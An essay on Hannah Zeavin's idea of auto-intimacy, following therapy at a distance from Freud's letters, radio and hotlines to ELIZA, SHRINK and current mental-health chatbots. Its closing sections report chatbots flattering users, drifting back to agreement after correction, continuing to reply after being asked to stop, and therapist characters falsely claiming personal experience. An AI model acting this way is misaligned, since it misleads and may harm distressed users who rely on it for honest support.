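# Hannah Zeavin's concept of auto-intimacy: self-help, therapy programs and chatbots

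## Zeavin's history of therapy at a distance

In the history of psychotherapy, auto-intimacy means a therapeutic relationship that a person carries on with themselves through a medium, such as a diary, a self-help text or a computer program, with no other person taking part. The historian Hannah Zeavin set out the concept in *The Distance Cure* (2021), a history of teletherapy, or therapeutic help at a distance by letter, broadcast, telephone, computer or video. Zeavin names the kind of closeness she finds in each of several media, and auto-intimacy is one of these names. They all rest on a general argument about what therapy consists of.

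Zeavin studies the history of technology and media alongside the history of psychoanalysis, psychology and psychiatry. In December 2025, the Yale Review's contributor page *Hannah Zeavin* listed her as associate professor of the history of science at the University of California, Berkeley. She told Emaline Friedman in a 2021 interview for the website Mad in America that she had trained at a crisis hotline in the San Francisco Bay Area and volunteered there on and off for about six years.

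*The Distance Cure* has five chapters, each on a different form of therapy at a distance. "The Written Hour" covers Sigmund Freud's treatments by post, "Mass Intimacy" covers advice columns and radio, and "The Far Voice" covers suicide hotlines. The fourth chapter, "Auto-Intimacy", is about computer programs and other techniques that people use on their own. The fifth, "Written Speech", is about the online therapy of the 1990s, when patients and therapists began to type to each other. Zeavin finished the book before the Covid-19 pandemic and later added a coda about it.

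Zeavin defines teletherapy much more broadly than usual. She told Lempres (2021), in *Should We Bring Them Back*, that she took "tele" literally, as "at a distance", so a letter or a radio talk counts just as a video call does. This definition lets her include broadcasts to listeners who cannot reply and programs with no therapist behind them, which most definitions of therapy would exclude.

### The triad

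Zeavin told the historian Charlie Williams, in an interview also titled *The Distance Cure*, that psychotherapy has involved some distance ever since Freud gave up touch for talk, even if it is only the width of a consulting room. In his early work, Freud had laid his hands on patients as part of hypnosis. Zeavin starts from this change in his method to argue against the way most people picture therapy, as two people talking in a room. Clinicians have often treated that scene as the pure case, with nothing between patient and therapist.

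In an office, speech carries communication across that distance, along with customs such as the fixed appointment, the fee and the layout of the room. In his review of the book for MindSite News, *Can Virtual Therapy Meet Our Need for Intimacy*, David Tuller reports that Zeavin counts this "frame" as an element of the treatment in its own right. Patients and therapists seldom notice it because it works. Media "first facilitate" the treatment "and then are put out of mind", in a line that the media scholar Elizabeth Ellcessor quotes in *Book Review*.

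Zeavin argues that therapy always involves a medium, so she replaces the dyad of patient and therapist with a triad of patient, therapist and medium. On this account, a therapist who moves from the office to the telephone exchanges one medium for another, rather than adding a medium to a relationship that had none.

Zeavin's claim that therapy always has a medium depends on a definition of "medium" broad enough to cover both a telephone cable and ordinary speech. A reader could object that this makes the triad true by definition, which is partly right. The claim is no help in judging whether a given medium is any good. It is useful because it leads one to ask what a particular medium makes easy or hard, and for whom, instead of comparing mediated therapy with therapy that supposedly has no medium.

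Zeavin also offers an explanation for why therapists overlooked the third party for so long. Freud constantly compared the mind to communication devices, likening memory to a mystic writing pad and the analyst's listening to a telephone call. Yet in his letters to patients he tried to play down the distance the post imposed. Zeavin told Williams that Freud and others suppressed the role of media to avoid charges of charlatanism, and that the habit persisted.

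### Freud's letters and the case of Little Hans

Zeavin's historical evidence begins with the letters Freud wrote from 1897 to his colleague Wilhelm Fliess about his attempt to analyse himself. *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy* (2022), a review of Zeavin's book in The Nation, explains that most scholars have read these letters as reports on work Freud did elsewhere. Zeavin reads them as the place where the analysis happened. Only half of the exchange survives because Freud burned Fliess's letters, as she notes in *Protective Distance*, a later essay on the book in Somatosphere.

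"Little Hans" is the clearer example because the patient was someone other than Freud. Hans was five years old and had become so afraid of being bitten by a horse that he refused to leave the house. His father, a follower of Freud's, asked Freud for help. Freud met the boy once. For the rest of the treatment, the father watched Hans, talked with him and sent reports to Freud, who wrote back with advice and questions. The father then put the questions to Hans and reported his answers. Freud later published the case, and it became one of his best known.

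Zeavin considers this a full analysis, conducted almost entirely by letter. The boy would not go outdoors and could hardly have travelled to regular appointments, but the letters brought the treatment to him. Zeavin told Lempres that it helped.

There are good reasons to doubt how well Hans's analysis worked. The Nation's reviewer cites a 1963 paper that examined the father's transcripts and found him suggesting answers to Hans, who would distractedly agree. Freud then took the answers as proof of his theories about childhood sexuality. The father questioned Hans face to face, so conducting the analysis by post did not cause the leading questions, but it left Freud with almost nothing to check the father's account against.

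Hans's case is strong evidence that Freud practised at a distance in the first years of psychoanalysis, so distance is not a late corruption of an originally face-to-face method. We cannot tell from the record whether his letters helped Hans as much as an hour in the same room might have.

### Distance and absence

Zeavin sums up her position in a sentence that she has repeated in several interviews and that Ellcessor quotes from the book, "distance is not the opposite of presence; absence is". Two people who are far apart can both be present, whereas absence means that one of them is not there at all. Freud was distant from Hans while he read the father's reports, but he was taking part in the treatment. A crisis line that nobody answers is a case of absence, however near the telephone exchange is. Zeavin thinks critics of teletherapy confuse the two when they conclude that a patient must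 be getting less because the therapist is somewhere else.

Zeavin replies that physical closeness is a poor guide to how close two people are in treatment. One of her cases comes from the online clinics of the 1990s, where licensed psychiatrists and psychologists treated patients who could not bear to come to an office. One woman had worked with her therapist online for years when, at the therapist's urging, she came in for a session. She found that she could not do the work face to face, and they immediately went back to online treatment.

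One patient's case cannot show how common such a reaction is, but it does show that being in the room is not always better, so therapies can't be ranked by closeness alone. Zeavin adds that therapy at a distance can be too intimate. She told Friedman about a colleague who wore noise-cancelling headphones for remote sessions and found the effect close to telepathy. Video has a similar effect because it keeps both people's faces in constant close-up.

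In a 2021 essay for the online magazine Future, Zeavin gave a further reason for avoiding the question of whether teletherapy is "good" or "bad": the debate tends to take place among people who already have a choice of treatments. For a patient who has no therapist within reach, or cannot pay for one, the merits of in-office therapy are irrelevant. She grants that care at a distance "certainly can be" a lesser form, but rejects the assumption that it must be. As The Nation's reviewer complains, this leaves open what standard should replace physical presence.

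### Mass intimacy and the intimate stranger

Distanced intimacy is Zeavin's general term for the closeness that a medium makes possible between people who are apart. Ellcessor explains that distance plays two opposite roles in it. The effort of bridging the distance can bring two people together, but the distance also keeps the other person from coming too near, which makes it easier to disclose things. Zeavin's essay in Future gives the example of a patient who can only express anger when alone in a room. This patient needs both contact with the therapist and physical separation from them.

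The balance between gap and shield differs by medium, and Zeavin speaks of "genres" of distanced intimacy. Radio's genre is mass intimacy, in which one voice reaches a very large number of people, each listening at home. The British psychoanalysts Susan Isaacs and Donald Winnicott used magazine columns and broadcasts in this way during the Depression and the Second World War. On the radio, Winnicott gave mothers whom the war had left to raise children alone psychoanalytic advice that few could have afforded.

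Other broadcasters used the same form for very different ends. Zeavin's chapter covers *The Voice of Fighting Algeria*, a station that helped unify the resistance to French colonial rule, and the American call-in host Laura Schlessinger, who offered "family values" as the cure for her callers' distress. Radio let them all speak to strangers as if in private, whether or not their advice was sound. Broadcasters' attempts at this mass intimacy are better documented than their listeners' experience of it. Zeavin concedes in her Somatosphere essay that she could not fully reconstruct what it was like to hear Winnicott, although some fan letters survive.

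A crisis line connects one caller with one listener, and each can respond to the other. Zeavin calls the listener an intimate stranger, someone who hears a person's most private concerns and reveals nothing in return. Crisis lines began with clergy. Chad Varah, an Anglican vicar in England, noticed that the crises in his parish often centered on questions that people could not bring themselves to ask even in a confessional. In 1953 he started a telephone service where they could ask them anonymously.

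Bernard Mayes, a gay Anglican priest, brought the idea to San Francisco in 1961. He advertised on the inside flap of matchbooks under the name Bruce, and let it be understood that gay callers were welcome. Psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a mental illness, and the police were raiding the city's gay bars. Mayes refused to let psychiatrists or trained social workers answer the telephones because he thought their professions judged both homosexuality and suicide too harshly. He also wanted to help callers without exposing them to punishment. Distance protected them, because nobody could report or lock up a caller they could not identify.

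According to the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine's summary of Zeavin's chapter, the hotline did away with therapy's fee, its office and often its trained expert, and callers had no assurance of ever reaching the same person again. Only speech and listening remained. Zeavin told Lempres that San Francisco's suicide rate halved within a year of the line's opening, but a citywide fall does not show that the hotline caused it, and she names no comparison that would.

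### Harm, and the form without a second person

Zeavin told Williams that her book is "in no way evangelising teletherapy", and some of the therapies in it did harm. The Nation's reviewer cites an example from the hotline chapter, in which churches and self-help organisations recruited people in distress through the same volunteer model that had sheltered gay callers in San Francisco. Zeavin told Friedman that today's suicide hotlines have links to policing, sometimes with lethal results. Mayes had tried to protect his callers from that danger.

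Zeavin is most critical of the commercial apps. She tried Talkspace, a company that connects paying users with therapists by text and video. Ellcessor reports from her account that Talkspace refers out any patient who mentions suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or sexual assault, so the people most in need may find their treatment cut short. Zeavin also points out that the study the company liked to cite in its support had 57 participants. More generally, she worries that promises of wider access end in poorer care for groups who already receive too little. Her own page on *The Distance Cure* also warns that care at a distance can become a back door for surveillance.

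Every case so far has involved a person at the other end. Freud wrote back, Winnicott spoke into a microphone, and a volunteer picked up the telephone. Even Freud's self-analysis was read by Fliess. A computer program that plays the therapist removes that person, leaving what Tuller describes as a dyad with "only one live participant". Zeavin classes this as auto-intimacy, the relationship with oneself through a medium. The concept fits awkwardly with her best-known sentence, because the hotline volunteer was distant from the caller but still present, whereas in auto-intimacy the second person is absent.

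## What auto-intimacy means, from the diary to the therapy program

Ellcessor quotes Zeavin's description of auto-intimacy as a "closed circuit of self-communication", which a written or automated medium makes possible. The Nation's reviewer also stresses that no other human is involved, and gives examples ranging from diaries to mood-tracking apps. Both reviewers are describing Zeavin's fourth chapter. In her interview with Williams, Zeavin summarized the chapter more narrowly, mentioning only "AI agents".

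Together, these accounts give three conditions for auto-intimacy: a person wants help with their own state of mind, a medium prompts them or records what they express, and no other person replies.

The condition that the writer wants help excludes most of what people write for themselves, such as shopping lists and weather logs, but it is still loose. Strong (2021), in *Book Review / Compte rendu*, writes that Zeavin uses "therapy" and "therapeutic" loosely, following popular more than professional usage. Yet Zeavin told Mad in America that a product offering wellness, companionship or coaching "is not therapy", whatever good or harm it does, and that nobody regulates it as therapy. The two positions are compatible if "therapeutic" describes what a person is trying to do and "therapy" describes a service that someone provides.

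The medium plays a larger role in auto-intimacy than in a telephone call. A hotline connects two people who are already apart, but for a person alone, the medium has to create the distance. Ellcessor writes that in automated and written therapies the mediation supplies both distance and direction. Writing a worry down gives distance because the writer can reread it the next morning almost as if someone else had written it. Direction comes from a question the person would not have thought to ask. In face-to-face therapy, supplying both is a large part of the therapist's job.

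### Diaries, workbooks and Freud's letters

A private diary meets all three conditions, though it gives little direction, so the writer has to come up with the questions as well as the answers. If the writer gives the diary to a therapist, who discusses it at the next session, it becomes part of an ordinary treatment.

Self-help books are harder to classify because they have authors. A self-help author cannot hear readers, just as Winnicott could not hear the mothers who listened to his broadcasts, so the lack of a reply does not distinguish auto-intimacy from mass intimacy. The reader's use of the book distinguishes them better. Someone who reads for the company of a wise and friendly voice is close to Winnicott's listeners, while someone who stops at each exercise to write an answer in the margin has begun to question themselves. The same book can be used in both ways, which suggests that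 auto-intimacy is a way of using a medium and not a property of certain objects.

The worksheets used in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) fit the definition best. CBT is a structured therapy that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. A typical worksheet has columns for what happened, what the person thought at the time, the evidence for and against that thought, and a more balanced version of it. The person filling it in reports a thought and then questions it, taking the patient's role and part of the therapist's. The worksheet's designer chose the questions in advance but never sees the answers.

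A mood tracker only turns the user's daily scores into a graph, which the user has to interpret alone. Many self-help courses add another person, a coach who looks at the scores and writes back.

Zeavin does not treat Freud's self-analysis as a case of auto-intimacy, despite its name. She told Mad in America that his "so-called self-analysis" was "just a tele-analysis". Freud was writing to Fliess, who answered his letters.

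Freud's letters to Fliess differ from auto-intimacy because Fliess could write back with something that had not occurred to Freud. Ellcessor reports Zeavin's view that the delay between letters let Freud talk "as if" with another person, and Strong adds that Freud imagined his correspondents while he wrote. Many diarists also imagine a listener, and Zeavin told Williams that every therapeutic relationship is an "as-if" relationship, in which patients replay earlier relationships and, with luck, work through them. Since diaries, letters and therapy can all involve an imagined listener, its presence doesn't distinguish auto-intimacy from other relationships.

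### How ELIZA made its replies

A computer program is harder to classify than a worksheet because it replies, although no person is replying. The earliest famous example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist following the approach of Carl Rogers, who taught therapists to reflect clients' statements back to them.

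Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scanned the sentence from left to right for words in its dictionary of keywords and found "you". Each keyword had decomposition rules, which are patterns for dividing a sentence. One rule for "you" was (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. This rule matched the sentence and divided it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".

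The program then applied a reassembly rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which the 3 stands for the third piece. It discarded "It seems that", replaced the 3 with "hate", and typed "What makes you think I hate you". The rule did not depend on the meaning of "hate", so it would have handled "admire" or "owe money to" the same way.

Some rules contained a little more psychology. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum also gave the example "I know everybody laughed at me", which has two possible keywords, "I" and "everybody". Using "I", the program would have replied "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have a particular person in mind, so a script could rank that word higher and produce "Who in particular are you thinking of". The insight came from Weizenbaum, who had written it into the script beforehand.

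When a sentence contained no keyword, the program typed a stock phrase or reused something from earlier in the session. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, a woman who has been describing her father types the single word "Bullies". The program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had retrieved an earlier line, though the question reads like a therapist's intuition. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that all the other replies respond only to the line just before them, and that any further continuity is the reader's illusion.

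Early users may not all have used the same version of ELIZA. In *Inventing ELIZA*, Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) describe finding Weizenbaum's original code in MIT's archives in 2021, and count at least five major versions. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), the recovered code lacks several functions that Weizenbaum's 1966 paper describes, including the stack that stored the keywords the program had found.

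Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a research platform rather than a treatment, to study how people and machines converse and how people interpret and misinterpret what they read. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

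### The user's share, and the ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum traced that assumption to the speaker, who credits the other party with knowledge, insight and reasoning. These are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation", and they help the speaker keep a sense of being heard. Together with the way the replies were constructed, this makes Zeavin's image of a closed circuit almost literal. In the exchange about hate, the user supplied the subject and the one word that mattered, then had to answer a question built from them. Weizenbaum wrote the stock phrase around that word, much as a worksheet's designer writes its headings.

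Weizenbaum's most famous piece of evidence came from his secretary. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and, as he wrote in 1967, "knew she was talking to a machine". One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In a later recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he said instead that he had sat her down at the keyboard himself.

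Weizenbaum took the secretary's request as proof of how well the program kept up the illusion that it understood. The concept of auto-intimacy suggests that she may simply have minded another person looking over her shoulder. People also want to be alone when they write in a diary, and nobody infers from this that they think the diary understands them. Neither version of the anecdote shows which explanation is right.

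Weizenbaum's reading anticipates what computer scientists now call the ELIZA effect, which 99% Invisible defines as the tendency to treat computers as human and to believe that programs understand when they do not. The effect is easy to confuse with auto-intimacy because both ideas draw on the same program. But auto-intimacy is something a person does with themselves, and it does not require a mistaken belief about a machine. A diarist practises it without believing that the paper understands. The ELIZA effect can also occur without auto-intimacy, as when a traveller believes that an airline's booking program sympathises about a missed flight but is only trying to get a new ticket.

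A conversation with oneself and a false belief about the program can also occur together, and with ELIZA they probably often did. If people keep talking because they feel heard, the false belief may sustain the conversation. Weizenbaum found this alarming, and later wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful, delusional thinking in quite normal people". Zeavin's term is gentler because it also covers people who know exactly what the program is and still get something from typing to it.

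### Why SHRINK's users lost their tempers

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who became a computer scientist, wanted a program that would treat people. He had worked in an underfunded state mental hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month. At Stanford he created SHRINK. According to The Nation's reviewer, he hoped it would deal quickly with patients as they arrived at a hospital.

Colby's work also influenced ELIZA, although the reviewer presents his program SHRINK as one of ELIZA's imitators. Slater, in *Chatbots*, writes that histories of ELIZA often overlook the influence of Colby, who published several years before Weizenbaum. Shrager notes that Weizenbaum thanked Colby in a 1963 paper for his advice. Colby, Watt and Gilbert announced their approach in *A computer method of psychotherapy* in February 1966, one month after Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA appeared.

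Colby, who seemed puzzled, wrote that almost everyone who took part in sessions with SHRINK ended up annoyed and frustrated. The Nation's reviewer reprints a session in which one user calls the program a stupid machine and says that they hate it. When SHRINK prompts them to say what they don't like about it, they answer that it has no feelings and, being just a machine, can't experience what they experience. The program then prompts them to say more "about such feelings".

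Zeavin uses auto-intimacy to account for the contrast with ELIZA. By the reviewer's account, she argues that some forms of auto-intimacy lend themselves to self-help better than others. The angry session fits this well, since the user complains that nobody is there to share their experience. Someone who wants a prompt for their own thoughts loses little when a reply is empty, because the next thought was going to be theirs anyway, but someone who came to be understood finds the same reply insulting.

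But there are simpler explanations. People trying DOCTOR for the first time were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. Weizenbaum admitted that the replies got worse very quickly when people stepped out of it. The SHRINK user had dropped any such role by the time they were abusing the machine.

Weizenbaum's 1967 paper also offers a rival explanation for the anger. He argued that people excuse a partner's odd replies for as long as they can, sometimes taking them as signs of depth. When the excuses become too many or contradict each other, people give up their flattering image of the partner altogether. On this view, the ELIZA effect had worn off for SHRINK's users, and auto-intimacy is not needed to explain their anger.

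The contrast is less clear than it looks, because at least one of Colby's programs could draw out the same confidences as Weizenbaum's. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (2020), an extract from a memoir by the writer Pamela McCorduck, describes a visit to Stanford by the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov in 1965. He sat down at a program of Colby's that McCorduck calls Doctor and typed that he was tired and far from home. It answered "Tell me about your family", and Yershov confided his worries about his wife and children in front of McCorduck and others, though he knew it was a machine.

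ELIZA's sample conversation also fits the theory poorly. The woman in it tells the program that it is like her father, that it is not very aggressive, and that it is afraid of her. She is playing a patient with strong feelings about a therapist rather than someone quietly examining herself.

Auto-intimacy plausibly describes what a contented user was doing, but the evidence is too thin to show that it explains why some users were contented and others enraged. Weizenbaum left only anecdotes, and Colby a general remark about his participants. A fair test would have had the same people use both programs with the same instructions.

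### Overcoming Depression and the turn to CBT

In 1991 Colby, by then at the University of California, Los Angeles, released Overcoming Depression, a program for people to run on their own computers. It promised to make patients "experts in their own depression". This put patients in the therapist's place, where SHRINK had put the computer, and is much closer to what Zeavin means by auto-intimacy.

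Colby does not seem to have thought of his programs that way. In *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, he called himself a psychiatrist interested in using programs "to conduct psychotherapy", which makes the program the therapist. He told a television interviewer that if a user typed that they felt depressed, the machine would sympathise just as he would. Auto-intimacy is Zeavin's interpretation of what happened when people used the programs, and Colby might well have rejected it.

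The National Institute of Mental Health stopped funding the project after a few years. The Nation's reviewer attributes this to the difficulty of turning a prototype into software that could plausibly replace a clinician. Colby blamed the institute's caution and predicted that private companies would pay once they saw how much money there was in "conversing computers".

Zeavin connects programs of this type to the rise of cognitive science in the 1970s, which studied the mind as an information processor and borrowed much of its vocabulary from computing. If a person's depression stems partly from faulty reasoning, a therapist can teach them to find and replace the faulty steps, and a programmer can write much of that teaching as a procedure. According to The Nation's reviewer, Zeavin argues that therapies meant to "reprogram" patients' thoughts displaced psychoanalysis because they suited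 a growing and profitable computer industry.

CBT is well suited to software because it was already divided into steps and gave patients homework to do alone. Psychoanalysis depends on what develops between patient and analyst over months or years, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a worksheet. Colby himself moved from psychoanalysis to a cognitive therapy program.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why psychoanalysis lost ground. CBT was also shorter, which made it cheaper, and its results were easier to measure in trials. Insurers would have had reasons to prefer it even if nobody had ever put it on a computer. Ellcessor observes that Zeavin's book touches on the decline of psychoanalysis, the dominance of CBT, and the roles of licensing and insurance, but doesn't treat them in detail. Computerised therapy also began before the shift that Zeavin describes, with ELIZA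 and Colby's first programs in the 1960s, though CBT gave it a form of treatment that could work without a therapist.

Ellcessor reports that removing the therapist seems in some cases to make the experience more pleasant and even more successful, because it allows "a fantasy of true anonymity and self-focus". Strong highlights Zeavin's phrase "frictionless feelings" for what people experience with automated CBT. The lack of friction can also be a drawback, since a good therapist sometimes creates friction on purpose. Someone who gives an evasive answer on a worksheet while working alone has to notice the evasion themselves.

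Later designers could combine CBT with conversation. The psychologist Alison Darcy founded the company behind Woebot, a chatbot that led users through CBT exercises. According to 99% Invisible, Woebot appeared as a small cartoon robot and was not presented as human. Users could work through an exercise without believing that anything understood them, as they could on paper.

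## Whether talking to a chatbot is a relationship with oneself

MIT Press published *The Distance Cure* in August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unlike ELIZA, which used prewritten phrases, ChatGPT composes new replies with a language model trained on very large amounts of text. Roughly one in three US adults now ask chatbots for personal guidance on matters ranging from work conflicts to depression, according to Columbia Magazine.

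The "AI agents" that Zeavin mentioned to Williams were the older programs. In June 2023 she discussed ChatGPT and mental-health chatbots at length on Bender and Hanna's podcast about exaggerated claims for AI, in the episode *Beware The Robo-Therapist* (2023). She never used the term "auto-intimacy" there and instead compared chatbots with crisis hotlines, but one conversation isn't enough to tell whether she thinks the term fits chatbots.

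### How Data & Society took up the term

The clearest attempts to apply the concept come from Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York, where a computer scientist and a medical anthropologist began a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support. In *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, written after the first round of interviews, Vecchione (2025) wrote that participants often described the chatbot less as a social partner than as a space where they felt "no shame" and did not have to worry about judgment. One said that using it was like shining a flashlight on their emotions, whereas therapy turned on "all the lights".

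Vecchione called this "auto-intimacy", in quotation marks but without naming Zeavin, and explained it as self-understanding without the exposure that human connection can require. This shifts the emphasis to avoiding exposure, which does not by itself make something a relationship with oneself, since a caller to an anonymous hotline also avoids exposure while talking to a volunteer.

Four months later, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025), in *All the Lonely People*, credited Zeavin and came closer to her meaning. They compared the chatbot to "a journal that talks back" and to a talking mirror. In their view, it "cannot surprise, challenge, or comfort beyond what the prompt allows", so over time the conversation can come to echo the user's own scripts. They also described using a chatbot as "talking to oneself via another", which leaves open what kind of "another" the chatbot is.

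*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest report on the project, though it neither uses the term "auto-intimacy" nor cites Zeavin. The researchers followed 18 adults in the United States over six months, all of whom already used a general-purpose chatbot at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. Everyone gave a first interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave exit interviews.

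Most participants had started with ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails, and drifted into personal matters without noticing. They valued a listener that responded immediately, cost little, did not judge them and helped them put feelings into words. Several had given up therapy because of the cost. But they also described dependency, and the diaries recorded sessions of fifteen minutes to four hours. One participant said that the chatbot's continual questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a conversation with a human therapist then resolved the problem.

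The study can show what such use is like, but not how common the benefits or harms are. The researchers recruited regular users and screened out anyone in acute distress. They acknowledge that their volunteers may be unusually reflective, and that keeping a diary may have made them more so. The three publications draw on the same project, so they are not independent confirmations that auto-intimacy fits.

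### One sentence in three media

Suppose someone writes "I ruin every friendship" in a diary. The next morning they reread the sentence, stop at the word "every", and remember a friend from school who still calls on Sundays. The writer made both the complaint and the objection, and the diary only stored the complaint until the writer was ready to disagree with it.

In ELIZA's best-known script, the same sentence would match the keyword "I", and the program could type "You say you ruin every friendship". The user would have supplied the idea and nearly all the words, while Weizenbaum supplied "You say" and the rule that changes "I" to "you". If the user wrote "I always ruin friendships", the program could ask for a specific example, a question Weizenbaum had prepared for the word "always".

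A language-model chatbot might reply that this sounds painful and that admitting it takes courage. It might add that "every" is a strong word and that people who fear rejection sometimes pull away first, then ask whether this happened with a recent friend. This reply is invented, but its warmth is typical. Columbia Magazine gives "That's an excellent question and you're smart to ask it!" as a characteristic opening.

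The user's four words contained no praise and no theory about rejection. The model produced both by calculating what should come next, one small piece of text at a time. After Babel's *Artificial Intimacy* explains that such models learn from huge collections of text from books and the internet. The company then adjusts the model, partly by having people rate its replies. Nobody wrote this particular reply, and nobody had to read the user's sentence for the program to produce it, but many people's writing and judgments contributed to it.

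The chatbot still has no information about the friendships except what the user types. A real friend might object that the user organised her birthday party last year and sat with her in hospital. The chatbot can question the word "every" and offer new interpretations, but it has no other source of facts about the user's life.

### The case that users meet only themselves

That lack of outside facts is the best argument for treating the conversation as auto-intimacy. Every specific detail in it comes from the user, who also decides which suggestions to accept. If the remark about rejection seems true to the user, it is because they have compared it with their own memories, as they might with a sentence in a self-help book.

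Users also choose what the chatbot is for. For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people who had used language-model chatbots for mental health support, and found that participants created their own support roles for the chatbots. In the Data & Society interviews, some people called their use a kind of mindful journaling. If a user sets the task, supplies the material and judges the results, it is reasonable to say that they are working on themselves.

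Garofalo and Vecchione go too far, though, when they say that a chatbot cannot surprise or challenge anyone beyond what the prompt allows. The theory about rejection could easily surprise the person who ruined the friendships. A short prompt sets a topic but leaves an enormous number of replies possible.

Some replies go well beyond interpreting what the user typed. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) quotes "therapist" chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that they or other users have made. According to the Consumer Federation of America's summary of the work, also titled *No License Required* (2026), the testers held an open-ended conversation with each of five popular therapist or psychiatrist characters. The quoted lines include "I've lived pieces of this too". A chatbot that claims to have had a similar childhood is adding something of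 its own, not reflecting the user's words. Another person may also have written the character's description, which makes it still harder to treat the reply as the user's own voice.

A person writing a diary can also just stop. Chatbot users can close the app, but they have to break off an exchange that the program is prolonging. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues told a chatbot to end the conversation and ask nothing more, and it still replied, saying it wouldn't bother her. Another complained that every chat ended with a series of questions.

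### The case that users experience another party

A user may feel that someone is there even if nobody is. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* quotes Vince Lahey, a chatbot user in Arizona, who valued having "someone that I could share more secrets with than my therapist". On this view, people open up because they feel they have company, and a theory that leaves out this feeling omits what matters most.

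The largest body of evidence for this comes from the University of Sussex, where researchers analysed feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, a mental health app. The university's account of the study, *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025), describes a loop in which users disclose something personal, then feel grateful, safe and free from judgment. This can lead to changes such as greater self-confidence and more energy. As the loop repeats, an intimate relationship develops. Users commonly called the app a friend, companion or therapist, and occasionally a partner.

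People don't usually call a notebook by these names, and 4,000 users is far more than interview studies can reach. But user feedback cannot show that closeness caused the improvement. Users might have become fond of the app after their mood improved, and those who felt nothing may have stopped using it without leaving a comment. Runyu Shi, one of the researchers, told Welstead that an emotional bond "sparks the healing process of self-disclosure", whereas the loop begins with disclosure and ends in a bond. Both may happen, but researchers would need to observe users over time to tell which came first.

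The company behind Wysa also encourages users to call the chatbot a friend. According to The Week's *Your therapist, the chatbot*, Wysa's cartoon penguin promises to be a friend "that's empathetic, helpful, and will never judge". Users who later call it a friend may be describing what they felt, repeating the company's word, or both.

*AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), a study of people with experience of depression, shows that people can also feel supported by a program while knowing that it is different from a person.

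The participants in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* tried a chatbot called Zenny, and many found it comforting. One said that reading its reply helped her stop feeling overwhelmed. But they distinguished this comfort from human support, which they thought a chatbot could not replace.

Chatbot users are hard to divide into those who examine themselves and those who respond to another party. One man in the Data & Society project did both, perhaps sometimes in the same evening. He told the researchers that the chatbot had helped him "dissect and pick my own brain", a remark that Garofalo and Vecchione use to illustrate auto-intimacy. In a later paper, Vecchione and colleagues attribute the same phrase to a participant who had built a romantic companion and talked to her for months. He knew that he was talking to "a literal robot that doesn't care", but his heart rate still went up.

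### The case that the company takes part

Both accounts leave out the company that runs the chatbot. The company influences the chatbot's replies and may keep the user's messages, though it doesn't appear as a character in the conversation.

The influence begins in training. Song and colleagues explain that companies employ people to rate a model's replies, then train the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. The company writes the raters' instructions. Current methods tend to treat disagreement among raters as noise and follow the majority. So if the chatbot comforts the person who "ruins every friendship" before questioning them, that order partly reflects what a company asked its raters to reward.

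Chatbots tend to agree with their users. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues called this "glazing", and many had written standing instructions against it. One wished hers would fight with her a little more. The researchers found that the chatbots drifted back towards agreement and were hardest to correct when people were upset.

When a chatbot agrees with its user, the conversation can seem more like talking to oneself than it is. Suppose a user writes that their friends always turn on them. A diary only records the accusation, but an agreeable chatbot sympathises. The user now seems to have a second opinion in their favour, although it is based only on the user's account. The chatbot reflects the user's view because of the way a company trained it, and that training also adds support for the view.

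Companies can also change this behaviour for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model after users complained that it validated them too much. When OpenAI retired the model behind the romantic companion, the man who used it said that the change had "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her on another platform and described the result as "a xerox of a Xerox". The publisher of a workbook also shapes what its readers think about, but cannot change the copies they already own.

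Another objection is that the conversations are stored. Vecchione and colleagues point out that the main US health privacy law does not cover them, that courts can subpoena them, and that some companies' terms allow training on them. Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn’t Be Your Therapist* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned users against treating ChatGPT as a therapist because of privacy concerns. One participant said that anyone who wanted to know their deepest fears could log in and read their questions.

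Zeavin raised this concern herself when she spoke to Bender and Hanna. The service can link what people say to who they are, even though a chatbot appears, she argued, to go one step further than the anonymous hotlines, because there isn't even a human listening and "now you can say anything". The privacy that makes the exchange feel like a diary may therefore be an illusion.

Storing conversations does not by itself make the company a participant in them. A brother who secretly reads a diary violates its privacy, but he has not helped to write it. Training and updating the chatbot give the company a share in the replies themselves, so they are a stronger objection to the idea of a closed circuit. If the company trains later models on stored conversations, the two objections combine, because one person's confession can then affect what the chatbot tells somebody else.

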